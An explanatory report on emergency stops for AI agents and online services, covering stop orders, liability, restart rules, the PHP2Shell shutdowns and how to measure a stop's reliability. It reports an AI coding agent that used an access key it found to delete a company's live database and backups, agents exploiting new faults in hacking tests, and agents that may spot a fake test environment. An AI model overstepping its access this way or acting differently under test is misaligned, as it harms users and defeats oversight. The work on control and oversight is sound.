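Courts normally hear both sides before they order a business to close. In an emergency, the harm done while a judge decides can be compared with the cost of a mistaken stop. Suppose a judge needs two days to decide, a mistaken two-day suspension would cost £20 million, and a dangerous model would do £1 billion of avoidable harm in that time. Stopping the model before the judge decides is then cheaper whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above about 2 per cent. If the suspected problem is unfair loan decisions that would do £1 million of harm in two days, stopping first is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 95 per cent, so the judge should nearly always decide first.

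So the power to order a stop before any review suits fast, severe harm and little else. California's proposal and the Kill Switch Act both grant this power. Article 79 gives the operator time to respond, which suits a biased recruitment tool much better than a runaway agent.

Even a quick review does not help much if the order has no end date. Perez notes that the Kill Switch Act sets none, and proposes that each order give its reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, and lapse after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. With an expiry date, the government has to go back to court or to the regulator, rather than the company. A company may also be tempted to wait out the order without fixing anything, so officials need to be able to renew it quickly.

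### Who pays for a wrong decision

A company that stops a harmless system loses sales, and its customers lose work. If it leaves a dangerous one running, strangers may suffer most of the harm. How soon the company stops a system will depend partly on how much of each loss the law makes it pay.

The same suspension would cause £20 million of losses if it is needless and prevent £1 billion of harm if it is not. Suppose the company bears £5 million of the losses and its customers bear the rest. Under the threshold *F* / (*F* + *L*), the chance of danger at which the company will stop depends on what it expects to pay.

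| What the company expects to pay | Chance of danger at which it stops |
|---|---|
| Its own lost sales, or a tenth of the harm | 4.8 per cent |
| Its own and its customers' losses, or a tenth of the harm | 17 per cent |
| Its own lost sales, or all of the harm | 0.5 per cent |
| Its own and its customers' losses, or all of the harm | 2 per cent |

Only the last row matches the 2 per cent that is best for everyone together. If companies must compensate customers for needless stops but expect to escape most of the blame for harm, they will wait until the chance of danger is 17 per cent. Companies that are fully liable for harm but not for needless stops will make the opposite error and switch the service off at the slightest doubt. Lawmakers therefore need to set the two liabilities together.

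At present companies probably expect to pay for a small share of the harm. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to make it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. If he wins, other developers will have a reason to stop their agents sooner. Customers' losses from a stop mostly depend on their contracts.

Officials don't personally pay for a needless stop or for failing to order a necessary one. They may fear blame for a disaster more than complaints about a needless stop, especially when thousands of customers each lose a little. If the product is popular and the company well connected, they may fear the complaints more. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to explain each order to Congress, but it would not compensate a company or its customers for a mistaken one. Paying compensation from the department's budget would give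 officials a reason to check the evidence first, though too large a bill might make them as reluctant to act as the pilots.

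## Restarting, repairing harm and judging the stop

If the clerk blocks the invoice agent on that Friday evening, somebody has to decide when it may pay suppliers again. Perez found no AI governance instrument that fully explains when a stopped system may resume. A company can let the system restart after a fixed wait, after it passes a trial, or after a named person has seen evidence that the company specified beforehand.

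### Ways to restart

Restarting after a fixed wait is enough when the cause goes away on its own. An overloaded server can work through its queue in ten minutes, and buyers may return to a falling market during a pause, though exchanges also hold an auction before normal trading resumes. But waiting won't remove forged invoices from an agent's queue. A hundred agents that stop together can also cause a new overload if they all restart at once, so programmers often add a random extra delay to each agent's wait.

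Software circuit breakers, which stop one program from calling another that keeps failing, add a trial. They have three states, named after the electrical breaker, in which current flows when the contacts are closed. Suppose the invoice agent gets exchange rates from an outside service:

- *Closed*: requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- *Open*: after five failures in a row, say, the breaker refuses every request for 30 seconds. The agent wastes no time waiting for answers, and the service has a chance to recover.
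- *Half-open*: the breaker lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, it closes. If one fails, it opens again for another 30 seconds or longer.

One successful request is good evidence that a dead service has recovered, but weak evidence that an intermittent fault is fixed. If an agent gets a fraction *f* of its refunds wrong, the chance that *k* trial refunds all come out right is (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5 per cent wrong, ten trial refunds will all be right 60 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The trial refunds also have to resemble the ones that follow, because a fraudster who notices that only small payments are going through can wait until the large ones resume.

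A person should decide when the cause may still be present, when nobody could undo a second round of harm, or when somebody may be working against the stop. That person needs a list of conditions, or the decision will depend on who argues hardest. For the invoice agent, the finance manager might restore payments once:

- staff have compared every payment since the first forgery with the bank's records;
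- they know how the forgeries got in, and the agent no longer pays a test forgery sent the same way;
- the agent has new logins and the old ones no longer work;
- the £10,000 limit has blocked a test payment that day.

The agent could then run with a limit of £2,000 an hour for its first week, so that any remaining fault would do less damage. Anthropic's models also came back in stages after the June suspension.

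### Restarting too soon or too late

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too soon in July 2026. It had repaired the faults it knew about, but within a day the agents were using others. A repair can also fail because the intruder still has a working login or key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attack on Zeabur, a company that runs customers' software. The attacker read more than 3.2 million records of customers' settings using administrator logins that Zeabur had missed when it changed its passwords after an incident in August. During the new attack, staff replaced another key, but the next scheduled backup copied the replacement. The attacker could read the backups and used the new key a few hours later.

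Restarting too late causes harm that is harder to notice, as customers wait or leave. In October 2026, two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, led many organisations to take services offline. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia tools and services* (2026), the foundation tried to keep Wikipedia and its other wikis running but shut many supporting services until they could run safely on repaired software. That condition was clear, but for some services the foundation relied on volunteer maintainers to meet it. Each had to make a change first, so the foundation warned that some services might stay offline for longer.

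When to restart depends on whether another day of checking would save more than it costs. For example, an online shop has stopped its refund agent because someone posted a trick for fooling it. Using staff instead costs £2,000 a day, and restarting the agent while the trick still works would cost about £38,000. If a day of checks cuts the chance that the trick still works from 20 per cent to 5, it saves an expected £5,700 and is worth doing. If a second day would cut the chance only from 5 per cent to 3, it would save an expected £760, which is less than the cost of the staff, so the shop should restart the agent.

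Companies should settle these rules before a stop, because people will be under pressure during one. Lost sales are visible and growing while the danger is uncertain, so most of the business will want to restart. The manager who ordered the stop may want to extend it, since nobody will blame a manager for one more day of caution. The rules also need a deadline. If the finance team never finds out how the forgeries got in, the conditions above would keep the agent off forever. After ten working days, say, the company should either accept the remaining risk in writing or retire the agent.

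### Repairing the harm after a late stop

People can cancel some actions afterwards, as exchanges did after the flash crash of May 2010 with trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier ones. The exchanges chose this cut-off only after the crash, so nobody trading that afternoon knew which trades would be cancelled. If a share had been worth $40, a sale at $15 was cancelled, but a sale at $18 stood and the seller lost $22. Cancelling could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $30 had the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and had to buy another share at $40 to deliver it. In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set out more clearly which trades exchanges would cancel.

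#### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access key on the user's machine. The key gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to order the deletion. A person who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which carried out the order immediately.

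The AI agent wiped PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too fast for any emergency stop that waited for a person, so the outcome depended on repair. Railway's first messages indicated that it could not recover the data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported that the founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Jacobs described the records made since the last usable backup, three months old, as permanently lost.

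On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Railway told Crane that it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway keeps backups at another site in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The recovery did not undo the disruption of those three days, when PocketOS's customers worked by hand and some could not find bookings for people arriving to collect cars.

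Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours. If an agent makes the same mistake again, people will have two days instead of nine seconds to catch it, even without a faster alarm. Abdelwahab writes for Railway and has an interest in presenting the problem as solved. The fix also protects only against deletion, and couldn't undo the harm if an agent emailed customer records to a stranger.

#### Telling the people affected

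When secrets have leaked, the victims have to protect themselves, and they can't start until somebody tells them. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated attack on Railway that October. An intruder got in at 07:28 UTC on the 20th, and Railway's engineers noticed six and a half hours later, at 13:58. The intruder decrypted settings belonging to at most 1.85 per cent of customers' workspaces, about 100,000. Such settings often include passwords for other companies' services. Railway could expel the intruder from its own systems, but only its customers could change many of those passwords.

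A company should send a first notice as soon as it knows which customers may be affected, and tell them exactly what to do. Changing a password may not be enough, for example, because a thief who has copied the file that keeps a user logged in will stay logged in until the service ends that session.

### Who pays for a needless stop

Much of the harm from a needless stop falls on people who had no say in it. During the PHP emergency, the payroll and staffing software company BambooHR warned of possible payroll disruption for customers in the United States, Canada and Ireland, according to Business Today's *What is PHP, and why did a decades old programming language take*. If that happened, the customers would have to sort out the problem and their employees would be paid late.

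Refunds usually cover little of the harm a stop causes. Suppose a business with 40 employees pays £300 a month for payroll software, and a one-day stop makes wages late. A refund for the day is £10, but if each employee pays £20 in bank charges, the staff lose £800. A supplier that had to cover such losses would be slower to stop its software, so it may work better for the supplier to pay for things that make a stop less harmful, such as a manual way to repeat last month's payments.

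Smaller companies are likely to suffer most when an AI model goes offline. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, says that large firms can afford to use several models, while small ones tend to depend on the same few.

### Judging the PHP stops of October 2026

Neither a fully successful early stop nor a needless one leaves any visible harm. The PHP emergency is a good test of how well evidence can tell them apart, because some organisations went offline while many others carried on.

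Researchers at the security company Calif found the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell in August with the help of an AI model. The details leaked before the planned date, and the PHP Foundation rushed out a fix on 21 October. An attacker might have used the flaws to take over a web server without a password. The British and American security agencies advised anyone who could not install the fix to go offline. The BBC restricted some pages, the telecoms company Orange suspended sites in dozens of countries, and 32 British government services closed, according to TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?*.

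Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reports that the network company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell within a day of the announcement, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attacks had worked on decoy servers, but the researcher who ran them had set them up to be easy to attack. About three weeks after the fix there were a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls with control pages open to the internet. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* explains that the attack was difficult because it required details of how each server used its memory.

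#### What the sites that stayed up can show

Sites that kept running without the fix provide a rough comparison. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that did not show the fix on 22 October. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, about 96 per cent had the fix two days after its release. On four cloud services where owners installed their own updates, 12.5 per cent had it after two days and 22.7 per cent after two weeks. If attackers had been able to break into ordinary websites at will, thousands of these owners would have been easy victims, and somebody would probably have noticed. So most ordinary sites that went offline for a day or two probably avoided little harm.

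That conclusion doesn't extend to every site that stopped. A bank or a government portal is worth much more effort to an attacker than a small shop's website. In the most serious case documented so far, according to Infosecurity Magazine, someone got through a firewall into a network affiliated with the US government and tried passwords on every user account. The version numbers are also imperfect evidence, because some suppliers fix PHP without changing the number. IPinfo excluded the sites it could identify as using such a supplier.

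Thefts may also come to light much later. One form of the attack read passwords from a server's memory and left no program behind to find. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly says that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months afterwards. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

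#### Judging the decision by what people knew

People who ordered a stop in October did not know how difficult the attack would be. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber security agency, told Politico that the agency's planners had expected attackers to be much faster. One research team built a working attack in less than a day.

Suppose an agency estimated a 10 per cent chance that attackers would take over its site within a day, which would cost £2 million, while closing the site for that day would cost £50,000. The threshold *F* / (*F* + *L*) is about 2.4 per cent, so closing was right on that estimate, even though nine out of ten such closures would turn out to be needless. One quiet October does not show that the estimate was wrong, because a 10 per cent risk comes to nothing nine times out of ten. By the formula used for the trial refunds, it would take 29 quiet emergencies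 in a row to make a true 10 per cent risk an unlikely explanation, because a risk that high would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time.

A good outcome can also make a slow decision look better than it was. According to Qubit's *A magyarorszag.hu leállása csak a jéghegy csúcsa volt* (2026), Hungary shut its main government portal at 12:30 a.m. on 22 October, eight and a half hours after the fix came out. The Dutch and Finnish governments had taken sites offline before there was a fix. The Hungarian ministry said it had waited until night because fewer people would be using the portal. It also said it had protected the portal against the most common attacks and had reliable information that nobody had broken in. The portal was back by 3:15 p.m. that day, although the minister had announced a 48-hour closure.

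The delay let people who needed the portal that evening use it, and nothing bad is known to have happened. But if attackers had been as fast as the German planners expected, the stop would have come late. The Hungarian officials may have judged the danger better than the others did, or they may have been lucky, and the outcome is consistent with both.

After stopping an AI agent that pays invoices, a company can check whether the stop was needed by letting a copy of the agent continue from the same point, with the same invoices and a fake bank, and seeing whom it would have paid. The test can mislead if a thief stops sending forged invoices once the real agent halts, or if a capable agent recognises that the bank is fake. It still works for many ordinary faults, and is easy to run if the company has saved the agent's records.

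### Measuring a stop over a year

A single stop is hard to judge, so a company learns more by tracking the same few figures over time. The table gives invented figures for the online shop, whose customer-service agent issues 400 refunds a day, averaging £30 each. When refunds rise unusually fast, a program blocks them, and staff take over for half a day while someone investigates.

| Measure | What the shop counts | Past year |
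|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong refund to the alarm | 20 minutes and 6 hours, in two real attacks |
| Time to stop | From the alarm to the last refund that goes out | Usually 5 seconds, at worst 4 minutes |
| False stops per year | Stops after which staff found nothing wrong | 9, each costing the shop £250 |
| Harm at the moment of the stop | Wrong refunds already paid | £400 and £2,900 |
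| Results of drills | Test attacks, some at night, that staff and software handled correctly | 23 out of 24 |
| Near misses | Wrong refunds that something other than the stop prevented | 6 |

Nine of the eleven stops were false, and those nine cost the shop £2,250. If each of the two real attacks would have cost £12,000 by the clerk's next daily check, stopping them saved about £20,700 in total. The £12,000 is an estimate, which the shop can improve by replaying the attacks on a copy of the agent. These figures leave out the effect on customers. The false stops took the agent offline for nine half-days and delayed about 1,800 refunds, so the shop should probably try to reduce them even though they cost it little.

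One detection time was 18 times as long as the other, so their average would mean little. In the slower attack, losses reached £2,900 before the alarm sounded. It may have been a slow theft that a weekly limit would have caught sooner.

Near misses are more common than harm and can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it fully. If the payment company rejects a £900 refund that the agent approved, the shop learns that its own check failed without losing the money. An increase in near misses may mean only that staff have become better at reporting them, and a manager who punishes high numbers will soon get fewer reports without any gain in safety.

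In a survey that the software company Kiteworks published in July 2026, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro.

### What a run without failures proves

None of the shop's measures counts attacks that its alarm missed. To look for these, someone has to check refunds at random. If a clerk checks 200 a month for a year and finds none wrong, wrong refunds are probably rare, but there could still be some.

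If each test has a chance *p* of revealing a failure, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the 95 per cent limit already used for drills. For the clerk's 2,400 refunds, the limit is 0.125 per cent. The agent issues 146,000 refunds a year, so as many as 180 could still be wrong, worth about £5,500, which the shop can probably accept.

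The rule applies only to a record with no failures, and the shop's drills include one. For one failure in 24, the corresponding limit is about 18 per cent, so the whole chain of software and staff might still fail that often.

A stop that guards against rare, severe harm is used so seldom that real use gives almost no evidence of its reliability. Suppose an AI company expects to need such a stop once in ten years. If it works the first time, the exact formula with *n* = 1 gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on its failure rate, so a single success rules out only a stop that almost never works. The company would need 3,000 years to collect the 300 successes that would show a failure rate below one in 100. A hundred companies with similar stops could collect the same evidence in 30 years if they shared their records.

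The company therefore has to rely on tests. False stops help a little, because each one tests everything that happens after the alarm, including whether the logins still work and whether anyone answers the phone, but they don't show whether the alarm would detect a real attack. To test that, the company has to simulate varied attacks, since sending the same forged complaint 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. It also has to start counting again when it replaces the agent's model or changes the alarm, because the old results came from a different system.
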